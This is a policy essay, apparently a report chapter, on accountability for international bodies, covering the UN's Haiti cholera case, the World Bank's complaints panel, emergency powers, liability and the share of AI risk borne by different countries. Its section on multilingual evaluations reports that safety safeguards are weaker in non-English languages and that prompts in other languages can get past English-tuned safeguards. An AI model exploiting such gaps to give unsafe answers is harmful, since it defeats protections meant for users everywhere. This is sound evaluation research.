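The strongest accountability mechanisms all make a body answer to managers, governments and funders. An inspectorate could therefore be highly accountable to them and still offer nothing to a laboratory that it closed by mistake. Peer review is the best addition for a body that handles secrets. The chemical weapons organisation sends samples to more than one outside laboratory, which makes one laboratory's error easier to catch without publishing the sample. The AI safety institutes' joint tests offer a similar check.

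Grant and Keohane think international organisations are generally more accountable than companies, campaign groups or informal networks of officials, though critics often call them unaccountable. They think the critics' real complaint is that these organisations answer mainly to powerful states. They rate informal networks poorly because it is often unclear who gave them their powers, and the public sees little of what they do. The network of AI safety institutes is an arrangement of this kind. Governments may find a network less threatening than a treaty body, but it could be harder for outsiders to challenge.

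All seven mechanisms respond to abuses after they occur, although fear of punishment may prevent some. An inspectorate that handles dangerous microbes also needs checks beforehand, such as requiring two independent officers to approve any transfer of samples.

### Cholera in Haiti

Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010, nine months after a devastating earthquake. A contingent of UN peacekeepers had just arrived from Nepal, where the disease was common. Victims later alleged in court that the UN had failed to screen the soldiers, and that untreated waste from their base had reached the Artibonite River, which supplied water to tens of thousands of people. The disease spread easily because only half the population had clean water and a quarter had decent toilets, according to the United Nations' *A new approach to cholera in Haiti* (2016).

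Philip Alston, an independent expert reporting to the UN, wrote in his 2016 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* that the scientific evidence pointed "overwhelmingly" to the peacekeeping mission as the source of Haiti's cholera epidemic. He put the toll at 9,145 dead and almost 780,000 infected. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Violations of the Right to Effective Remedy* gives a later count of at least 9,789 dead and 819,000 sickened.

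The UN had promised in advance to deal with such claims. The 1946 convention that gives it immunity from lawsuits also requires it to provide ways of settling private disputes. Its agreement with Haiti called for a standing claims commission, as *Access to Justice for Victims of Cholera in Haiti* explains. The UN never set one up there, or for any other peacekeeping mission.

In November 2011, 5,000 victims filed claims with the UN. They asked for an apology, compensation and investment in water and sanitation, according to the Institute for Justice and Democracy in Haiti, which supported them (IJDH, 2020). In February 2013, the UN rejected the claims as "not receivable", saying they would require a review of political and policy matters. *Extracting Accountability* adds that the UN's legal office told its officials not to discuss responsibility in public.

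Victims then sued in New York. The UN did not appear in court, but the US government argued for its immunity. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the UN keeps its immunity even if it fails to offer another way of settling claims. The convention allows only one exception, an express waiver by the UN itself, and nothing in the text makes immunity depend on the promise to settle disputes.

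The UN announced a new approach to cholera on 19 August 2016, the day after the ruling. On 1 December, in his *Remarks to the General Assembly on a New Approach to Address Cholera* (Ban, 2016), Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told Haitians that the UN was "profoundly sorry for our role". In *UN “Profoundly Sorry” for Haiti Cholera Outbreak* (Global Issues, 2016), his deputy, Jan Eliasson, called the ruling a "triggering" point for the apology. Once the courts had protected the UN from lawsuits, it could accept moral responsibility without legal risk.

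### The money that did not come

Ban asked governments for about $400 million in voluntary contributions over two years. Part of the money would go toward fighting the disease and improving water and sanitation, and the rest toward helping the people and communities that had suffered most. He left open whether families of the dead would receive money, which would have required identifying the victims and being sure of enough funding.

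By February 2017 the UN had raised about 2 percent of the total, the Jamaica Observer (2017) reported. David Nabarro, who led the appeal, said he had "never found it so hard to raise money for an issue". The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) shows that by the end of 2025 the UN's cholera fund had received $21.9 million, about 5.5 percent of what Ban had requested, and had 56 cents left. The United States gave $10 million, and Belize, Grenada and Palau gave $79 each.

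These figures leave out aid through other channels, such as the much larger sums that the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank committed to Haitian water and sanitation. The fund is a better measure of what victims received as redress. The two UN agencies that ran its community projects got $12.3 million, roughly $1,260 for each recorded death, and spent it on projects such as water points and a youth centre, not on payments to families. The projects reached 43 communities, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *UN Haiti Cholera Response Multi-Partner Trust Fund 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Cholera returned in October 2022 and had killed another 1,351 people by the end of 2024.

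Public reputation was the only one of the seven mechanisms that clearly moved the UN to respond, and it took six years. Ban called the outbreak a blemish on the reputation of peacekeeping. This pressure led to an apology but could not make member states pay. Haitian families had no equivalent way to seek compensation to that of José Bustani, the dismissed head of the chemical weapons organisation, who could take his case to a tribunal and win damages because he was an employee.

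There is still a good case for immunity, because without it a hostile government could use its own courts to obstruct peacekeepers, or an AI company could sue inspectors wherever it expected a friendly judge. An inspectorate could keep its immunity from national courts but accept claims before an independent tribunal. Members would have to fund a compensation reserve through their regular dues because, as in Haiti, they may give little once the harm has happened.

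### When a body deserves support

Buchanan and Keohane ask what gives an international body the right to make rules, and they reject three simple answers. The first is consent by states, which is not enough because a dictatorship cannot pass on legitimacy it lacks. The second is consent by democracies, which matters more. Buchanan and Keohane presume that a body without it is illegitimate, but it does little to justify the body's authority to people who live outside those democracies. The third is a worldwide democracy, which is not achievable for now.

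They propose three standards instead:

- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the body does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it provides benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed.
- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct broadly matches its own procedures and goals.

A body has a stronger claim to support when it meets more of these standards and meets them more fully. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq is an example of a failure of integrity. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle, and UN overseers did not follow their own procedures. The UN's handling of the Haitian claims failed the same standard, since it claimed the immunity in its convention but did not fulfil the duty that came with it. Peacekeeping may still pass the test of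 comparative benefit, which would be a reason to reform it rather than abolish it.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a body meets the standards. Buchanan and Keohane suggest watching how it handles requests for information, because a persistent refusal to provide what critics need is itself grounds for suspicion. They also want outsiders to be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including who has the right to complain.

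Answering to the public is awkward for an inspectorate, which has good reasons to keep secrets. It could let a few outside reviewers with security clearance see everything and report publicly on whether it had followed its own rules, without revealing what it had found inside a laboratory.

### A complaints process that people can use

The World Bank shows that an international body can let affected people complain without giving up its immunity. Its board created the Inspection Panel in 1993, after protests over a dam on India's Narmada River that displaced many people. Two or more people can complain if they believe the Bank has harmed them, or is likely to, by breaking its own policies. The panel's three members each serve a single five-year term and can never work for the Bank afterwards, so they have little reason to please its managers.

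The panel received roughly 130 complaints in its first 25 years and fully investigated about a quarter of them. Some complaints had large effects. The Bank withdrew from the Arun III dam in Nepal in 1995 after the panel's first investigation. In 2015 it cancelled funding for a Ugandan road project after residents complained that road workers had sexually abused girls, and it later supported a programme to help the victims.

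The counts show that people use the process, but don't measure how many ended up better off. The panel cannot order compensation, and the Bank's managers write the plan for fixing the problems. Cancelling a project may leave people with the damage but no road. Because the panel checks whether the Bank followed its policies, it offers little help to someone harmed by a bad policy that staff followed correctly.

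An AI or biotechnology inspectorate could copy the panel's open access and secure terms, then add the power to award compensation. In Haiti, even a panel without that power would have given victims an independent finding of fact years before Alston's report.

### Emergency powers

Complaints and tribunals take time, and a body that deals with extreme risks may say it cannot wait for them. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) warn that people may use fear of human extinction to justify dangerous measures. Their later version (2024) describes a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by taking more power and hiding how they use it. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and parts of it supported mass surveillance for years. Nuclear weapons led the United States to give the president alone the power to order a launch.

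Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers accounted for each disaster's severity. This is useful evidence against assuming that emergency powers save lives, but governments that handle disasters badly may also be more likely to use them. Cremer and Kemp would have assemblies of ordinary citizens consider proposals for reducing extreme risks, because they think citizens would reject reckless sacrifices.

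Defenders of emergency powers can reply that some dangers develop faster than an assembly can act. If a laboratory is about to release an engineered virus, the decision to stop it has to come before the release. They can also argue that extinction is permanent, while voters can remove a government that overreacts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that if a technology let individuals destroy civilisation, only extensive surveillance and policing might prevent it. Cremer and Kemp answer that such a system could become a permanent tyranny, and that stopping the technology may be easier than he assumes.

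The reply is convincing for brief, reversible actions. Suppose that a pause in an AI training run would cost *C*, and that waiting for a vote carries a probability *q* of a disaster costing *L*. Acting first makes sense when *qL* > *C*. If *L* is $100 billion and a three-day pause costs $20 million, *q* need only exceed 0.02 percent. For a permanent power that did $50 billion of harm, *q* would have to exceed 50 percent. But because the threshold for a pause is so low, officials could justify one almost every week, so the rules must limit how often pauses happen as well as how long they last.

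Existing emergency rules suggest how to limit an AI body's emergency powers. Under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless its head renews them. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless parliament extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60 percent. An AI body could let its director order a short pause without a vote, require a larger majority for each renewal, and publish the reasons afterwards.

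Citizens' assemblies could help write those rules before any emergency, which would largely answer the objection that assemblies are too slow. Disclosure after an emergency also matters. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the World Health Organization kept the names of nearly all its emergency advisers secret to protect them from outside pressure. When critics learned that some had ties to drug companies, many suspected corruption. A later review found no misconduct but criticised the secrecy.

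### Companies with more power than most states

Guterres told the Bridgetown summit in November 2026 that power was moving from states to a few companies and individuals, and allAfrica reports that he called the change "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". Few governments could build or even properly test a frontier model. Yet treaties generally bind states, and an international body can usually exercise authority over a company only through the government of the country where the company operates.

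Grant and Keohane find that companies face mainly market and reputational pressure at the global level. Such pressure can work on a famous brand, as when campaigners against sweatshops targeted Nike. It works less well when the harm falls on strangers, because shareholders and customers may not mind if a company's AI agent damages a foreign bank, as long as the product is good.

A few international bodies can penalise companies directly because they control something the companies want.

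| Body | Penalty | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank | A ban from contracts that it funds | The contracts |
| International Seabed Authority | Fines, or loss of a mining contract | A recognised right to mine the deep seabed |
| European Commission | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose AI | Access to the EU market |

The arrangement fails if the company can get the same thing elsewhere. In 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, applied to the United States for permission to mine the international seabed. The United States has never joined the treaty that created the Seabed Authority. An AI developer with chips, customers and a supportive government at home could ignore an international body in much the same way.

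Contracts are another way to bind companies. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing companies signed a safety agreement with trade unions that provided for binding arbitration. One brand later paid $2.3 million to settle a case under the agreement. More than 170 countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards, so an AI developer that signed a similar contract with an inspectorate could face a claim in any of those countries where it had assets. But the clothing companies signed only after a disaster had damaged their reputations, and an AI developer would also need a reason to sign.

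## Which countries create the risk, reduce it and bear the harm

A country can create a risk, act or pay to reduce it, or suffer the harm, and different countries often do each of these. A developer that signed a contract with binding arbitration would promise to pay people it harmed in other countries, but governments have rarely made that promise about the technologies they build or host.

| Case | Who creates the risk | Who acts or pays to reduce it | Who bears the harm | Evidence of harm |
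|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, 1946–1958 | The United States | The United States, in part | The islanders | Measured |
| Virus samples and vaccines | No single country; outbreaks can start anywhere | Countries that report outbreaks; vaccine makers and their funders | Everyone, but longest where vaccines arrive last | Measured |
| Solar geoengineering | Any state that sprays reflective particles | The same state, which hopes to reduce warming | Countries whose rainfall changes | Forecast |
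| Advanced AI | Mainly companies in the United States and China | Those companies, their governments and testing institutes | Potentially every country | Partly measured, partly forecast |

The United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands while it administered them on behalf of the United Nations. The largest test, in March 1954, spread fallout over inhabited atolls. A 1986 agreement provided a $150 million fund and closed American courts to further claims. The tribunal created by the agreement awarded more than $2 billion, but the fund ran out after paying a small part of it, so the islanders bore most of the cost themselves.

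Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A country might do this to protect itself from warming caused by other countries' emissions, and in doing so change rainfall in a third group of countries. Haywood and colleagues reported in 2013 that large volcanic eruptions in the northern hemisphere had preceded three of the four driest summers in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, between 1900 and 2010. Their models suggested that spraying only in the southern hemisphere would make the Sahel wetter, so the harm depends on where a country sprays. In 2022 an American start-up released small test balloons in Mexico, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban on such experiments.

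Jones (2023) argues in *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’* that researchers who study global catastrophes overlook differences in which countries create the risk, reduce it and bear the harm when they concentrate on accidents and malicious individuals. Her main example is climate change. The United States produced about 25 percent of human carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, and Africa about 3 percent, yet the most exposed countries are mostly poor and emitted little. Poorer countries refused to cut emissions without financial or technical help, and Jones attributes thirty years of disagreement to rich countries' reluctance to offer it.

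Her account also shows why assigning duties by category is risky. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits only for countries on a 1992 list of industrialised economies. China, Brazil and South Africa were not on the list, and their economies and emissions grew rapidly. An AI agreement would remain suitable for longer if it tied each country's duties to something negotiators can remeasure every few years, such as computing power.

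### Computing power and language

The United Nations scientific panel reports that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15 percent, and all other countries share 10 percent. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions in all other countries 13. These figures show where the risks of frontier models mostly originate, but they are a poor guide to the origins of fraud or other misuse that needs little computing.

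The best measurements of unequal results compare how AI models perform in different languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven kinds of task in English and 14 African languages. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages. In mathematics it scored 82.4 and 59.9. A shortage of training text probably explains part of the gap. In one large non-English web collection, Russian accounts for 13.3 percent of the documents and all African languages together for less than 0.5 percent.

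The newest large models have nearly closed this gap on some tests. According to Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Claude Fable 5.2's score in Yoruba, a West African language, is 98.5 percent of its English score on a test of general knowledge. For the company's smaller Haiku 5.5 model, the figure is 87.0 percent. The remaining gap will therefore most affect people who can afford only small models.

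They may also pay more for the same work. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model processes as a unit. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured how many tokens the same sentences need in 20 African languages. With the system GPT-5 uses to split text into tokens, the median language needs 1.88 times as many as English. Amharic costs 7.4 times as much as English, so a clinic in Ethiopia with a fixed budget could process less than a seventh as much text in Amharic as in English.

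Evidence about safety is more limited. Government institutes, including Kenya's, tested two older open-weight models (which anyone can download) in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that they were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules.

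A smaller test found a wider gap. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), researchers put 75 harmful requests to a small Llama model in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3 percent) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The gap could be smaller than it looks, because a true English rate of up to about 4 percent is consistent with no unsafe answers in 75 attempts. Another AI model judged the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers.

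*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models with the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages and found that the safety verdicts agreed across languages only 12.8 percent of the time. Some models missed dangerous content, while others refused harmless requests.

Rich countries have their own reasons to care about these gaps. Tests for dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities are mostly in English, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), but attackers can write in any language. Someone in London could use a Swahili prompt to get past a safeguard that works in English, so paying Kenyan experts to test a model in Swahili would protect people in London too.

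### Harms that are still forecasts

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) makes six predictions about AI systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable work.

| Predicted harm | Why the Global South may be more exposed |
|---|---|
| Lost jobs and export income | Many economies rely on low-cost labour, including offshored office work |
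| More destructive wars | Armed conflict is more frequent, and foreign powers supply weapons |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | Courts, regulators and campaign groups are often weak |
| Manipulation | People trust AI more and have had less schooling on average |
| Loss of cultural independence | Western media already have a strong influence |
| Loss of control over AI | Everyone is exposed, including people with no say in how companies build it |

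The evidence for the six predictions varies a good deal. The prediction about repression rests partly on accusations that governments in Uganda and Zimbabwe already use AI to watch journalists and opponents. The prediction about manipulation relies more on inference. Surveys find more trust in AI in countries such as India and Brazil, and other studies link less education to belief in misinformation, but neither measures whether AI manipulates people there more successfully than elsewhere.

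The economic prediction is plausible but uncertain. If AI can do the work of a call centre, a company in Ohio has less reason to pay for one in Manila. But the effects so far differ even among rich countries. The UN panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15 percent in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Denmark. Researchers could test the prediction by tracking offshored service jobs in the countries that depend on them.

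The three roles also can't always be sorted by country. In cases of repression, a government may buy surveillance software abroad and use it on its own citizens, so the country that suffers the harm also helps create it. Money for "AI capacity" could make this worse if it went to the ministry that runs the surveillance. Compensation would be useless for the last prediction, a catastrophic loss of control. Countries without AI companies can protect themselves from that only by influencing the countries that have them.

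### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to divide burdens and benefits between states with and without nuclear weapons. States without them agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

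The two sides have not kept the bargain equally well. Nearly all the states that promised to forgo nuclear weapons have kept their word, and the IAEA has helped many of them use nuclear techniques in medicine and farming. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the treaty's five nuclear powers has disarmed. The treaty requires negotiations on disarmament but sets no deadline or penalty.

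In 2014 the Marshall Islands took nine nuclear-armed states to the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's authority in such cases. In 2016 the court dismissed the claims against all three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the court's president decided it with a casting vote. Countries that accept limits on AI in exchange for help would be wise to ask for dated commitments and a right to suspend their own duties if the help does not come.

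### Paying for substitutes

China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals. They wanted to make refrigerators cheaply for growing populations and objected to buying new chemicals from companies in the countries that had done most of the damage. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which richer members pay into. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

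The fund covers the extra (or "incremental") cost of switching to a safer chemical, not the cost of a whole factory. A country gains from joining when *T* + *b* > *c*, where *T* is the payment, *b* is the benefit it gets from a healthier ozone layer and *c* is the extra cost. If the extra cost is $100 million and the country values the benefit at $30 million, any payment above $70 million is enough. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves spending, so neither group can run the fund alone.

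Richer countries have since contributed more than $4 billion to the fund, and every UN member has joined the protocol. The timing of China's and India's decisions is good evidence that the money mattered, though the threat of trade restrictions on countries outside the protocol also helped, as did the substitutes already coming onto the market.

The protocol also had an independent check on results. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising when they should have been falling. Using air measurements, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up enforcement, and emissions fell again. Air samples cannot show what an AI laboratory is doing, so an AI fund would need other evidence that its recipients do not control.

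### Samples in return for vaccines

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization's laboratories. The country had recorded more human deaths from the virus than any other. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The refusal put everyone at risk, which gave Indonesia bargaining power. Without the samples, scientists elsewhere could miss a change that let the virus spread between people.

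The 2009 swine flu pandemic supported much of the complaint, because rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine and donated doses began to reach poorer ones only in 2010. In 2011 the organisation's members adopted a framework for influenza, under which laboratories share their samples and vaccine makers that use them sign contracts promising benefits in return. These contracts should give the organisation roughly a tenth of future pandemic flu vaccines. Companies that use the laboratory network also pay the organisation a combined $28 million a year.

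The framework covers only influenza, so it did not apply to COVID-19. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Reporting a danger could also harm the country that reported it. After South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern Africa within days.

The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 would extend the exchange to other diseases. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer the World Health Organization 20 percent of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests. They would donate at least half of that and offer the rest at affordable prices. Low- and lower-middle-income countries have nearly half the world's people, so even full delivery would leave them with less than an equal share. Members left the details to an annex due by May 2026.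 The agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications.

Genetic data made the annex hard to negotiate. Companies began designing COVID-19 vaccines from a published genetic sequence, before they had a sample of the virus. If anyone can download a sequence anonymously, the country that shared it has nothing left to bargain with. Developing countries therefore wanted users to identify themselves and accept terms, while others feared that registration would slow research. AI developers collect text and speech from poorer countries in much the same way, and the people who supplied this data have little bargaining power once a model has been trained on it.

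### Does sharing technology spread the danger?

The main disagreement about these remedies is whether sharing technology persuades countries to accept limits or gives more of them the means to do harm. Nuclear history provides evidence for both views. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

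Political scientists disagree about how typical this was. Matthew Fuhrmann's 2009 study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements concluded that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons. He suggested that these programmes attract scrutiny and make sanctions more damaging. Both could be right, because Fuhrmann's agreements include training and research reactors, whereas Miller looked at energy programmes. Countries that already wanted a bomb may also have sought out cooperation, which would make the help look more dangerous than it was.

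The ozone fund avoided the problem because it paid for safer chemicals, which nobody could use to make ozone depletion worse. AI has no equally safe substitute, but some ways of sharing it are much safer than others.

| What a country receives | What it gains | What danger may spread |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods and trained staff | It can judge models for itself | Some knowledge of how safeguards fail |
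| Access to a model on the developer's computers | It can use the model without owning chips | Misuse, though the developer can monitor and block users |
| Time on a shared pool of chips | It can adapt models to local needs | Hidden training, unless the operator checks large jobs |
| A model to download | Its data can stay at home and nobody can withdraw the model | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies |

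The last row is the hardest to judge. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Ugandan group adapted Qwen 3, a Chinese open-weight model, to the country's languages. The resulting models understood most of those languages better than any other available model. A foreign company might never have found this work profitable.

*Minding the AI Power Gap* (Gruver-Barr and LaForge, 2023) defended openness more generally, arguing that "AI is not a weapon of mass destruction; it is software." It said that attempts to contain AI models would fail and leave poorer countries further behind. But software can be dangerous, and models are far more capable now than in 2023. The UN panel warns that the developer of an open-weight model cannot see or stop its misuse, which matters more as such models become able to threaten national infrastructure.

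Sharing reduces the total danger only if the recipient's better conduct outweighs the new opportunities for misuse. If a country had a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a serious accident, and joining an agreement halved that chance, sharing would be worthwhile as long as it added less than one percentage point of new risk. Training Ugandan testers would almost certainly reduce the total danger. Sharing a frontier model that could help someone attack a power grid might not, even if it brought several countries into the agreement. Openness is easiest to defend for models like Sunflower, which are well below the frontier.

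### Who would pay for AI capacity

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Xinhua reports that participants in the Bridgetown summit also wanted regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Both were still proposals in November 2026.

A pool of 10,000 H100 chips would be large enough to be useful. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, it would cost around $310 million, before buildings, electricity and staff. That is close to one year of the ozone fund's budget, which was $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The pool would need supervision, because it could complete a training run at the limit set in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about three days. Its operator would have to check what large jobs were for.

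The table divides a $320 million bill among countries in two ways, first by each country's share of AI computing power and then by the scale that sets dues for the UN's regular budget.

| Basis | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power | $240 million | $48 million | $32 million |
| UN dues, 2025–2027 | $70 million | $64 million | $186 million |

Dividing the bill by computing power would charge the countries that create most of the frontier risk, and the shares would change as the industry moved. But three-quarters of the money would then depend on a US government that has been leaving international bodies. Dividing it in the same proportions as UN dues would spread the cost more widely, but countries with hardly any AI industry would pay for a problem they did not create. China would also have to decide whether it was a donor. Under the Montreal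 Protocol, it counts as a developing country and has received money from the treaty's fund.

Gruver-Barr and LaForge thought direct payments from rich countries to poor ones had no realistic chance. They suggested a partnership like Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which combines money from governments, foundations and companies. Such a partnership can start without a treaty, but its donors can stop giving. The UN's appeal for Haiti shows how little donors may give even after an admission of responsibility.

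A levy on AI chips would be steadier. At H100 prices, a 1 percent charge on a million chips would raise about $310 million, enough to buy the pool. Collection would be simple because so few companies make advanced chips. Buyers, mainly American technology companies, would bear most of the cost at first and then pass it on to their customers. But the United States would have to agree, because most of the buyers and the leading chip designer are there.

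Money alone may achieve little. The UN panel describes an AI system in India that helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. It prevented blindness because a network of clinics could already treat the patients it identified. A fund that paid only for chips could leave a country with a data centre but nobody able to act on its results.

### Making the source of the harm pay

Space law has the clearest rule on who pays for damage in another country. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object, pays for its launch or provides the launch site must compensate anyone the object harms on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. For collisions in space, the victim has to prove fault.

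In January 1978 a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability. Canada's is still the only formal claim made under the convention. The convention provides for a claims commission if talks fail, but the commission's decisions are binding only if both states have agreed to be bound.

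Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley wants AI companies to accept a similar duty. At the Bridgetown summit, an interviewer asked her whether a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She said yes, according to allAfrica.

Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, but only if the payments are large enough. A precaution that removes a 1 percent chance of $1 billion in damage is worth $10 million to the world. A developer that expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage will spend no more than $2 million on the precaution. Canada recovered only about a fifth of what it spent on the satellite, even though it could prove whose satellite it was.

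A bank in Barbados might be unable to do that. An attacker could run a downloaded model on rented computers, and several companies might share the blame for a modified one. Governments accepted strict liability for satellites when few countries launched them, but they would hesitate to guarantee every action of millions of AI agents. Treaties on nuclear accidents offer a compromise, in which a plant's operator must carry insurance and pay up to a limit, regardless of fault. These treaties don't help victims if the responsible state hasn't joined them. The Soviet Union hadn't, and it paid other countries nothing after Chernobyl.

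Mottley also wants the contract of sale to let her government cut off a company's models in an emergency. The contract would need to specify who can order the cutoff, how quickly the company must comply and what happens to hospitals or banks that depend on the models. If the government never tests the cutoff, it may fail when needed or do more damage than the fault it was meant to stop.

The company, or its government, can cut off Barbados's access too. The UN panel refers to the coercive power of withdrawing computing support from countries that rely on it. A downloaded model would free Barbados from that threat, but the developer would also lose control of any copies that caused trouble. A practical arrangement would be to use a frontier model under contract for demanding work and a simpler local model to keep essential services running.

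### How to tell whether a remedy works

Donors tend to count what they provide, such as courses, chips or signatures. None of these shows that anyone is safer.

| Remedy | Better evidence | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity fund | Local testers find faults and developers fix them | The number of people trained |
| Shared chips | Local teams build systems that people go on using | The size of the pool |
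| Vaccine sharing | Doses arrive in the first months of a pandemic | The percentage promised |
| Liability | Victims recover most of their losses within a year or two | The number of states that sign |
| National cut-off power | A drill stops the model while hospitals keep working | A clause in a contract |

Kenya's AI safety institute tested AI agents in Swahili for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) praises the work but notes that it did not cover harmful content or jailbreaks. People who hear that a national institute tested AI in Swahili might assume that it checked for those too. Swahili was also one of the three languages in which AI judges disagreed most with human judges, so a fund that wanted reliable results would have to pay people to read the answers.

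If a capacity fund could not afford to start everywhere at once, it could choose the first countries by lot and compare them fairly with those still waiting by measuring the same outcomes in both. The tests would have to be larger than most existing ones. Researchers would need about 340 prompts per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in unsafe answers from 9.3 to 4 percent, while the Llama test used 75 in each language.
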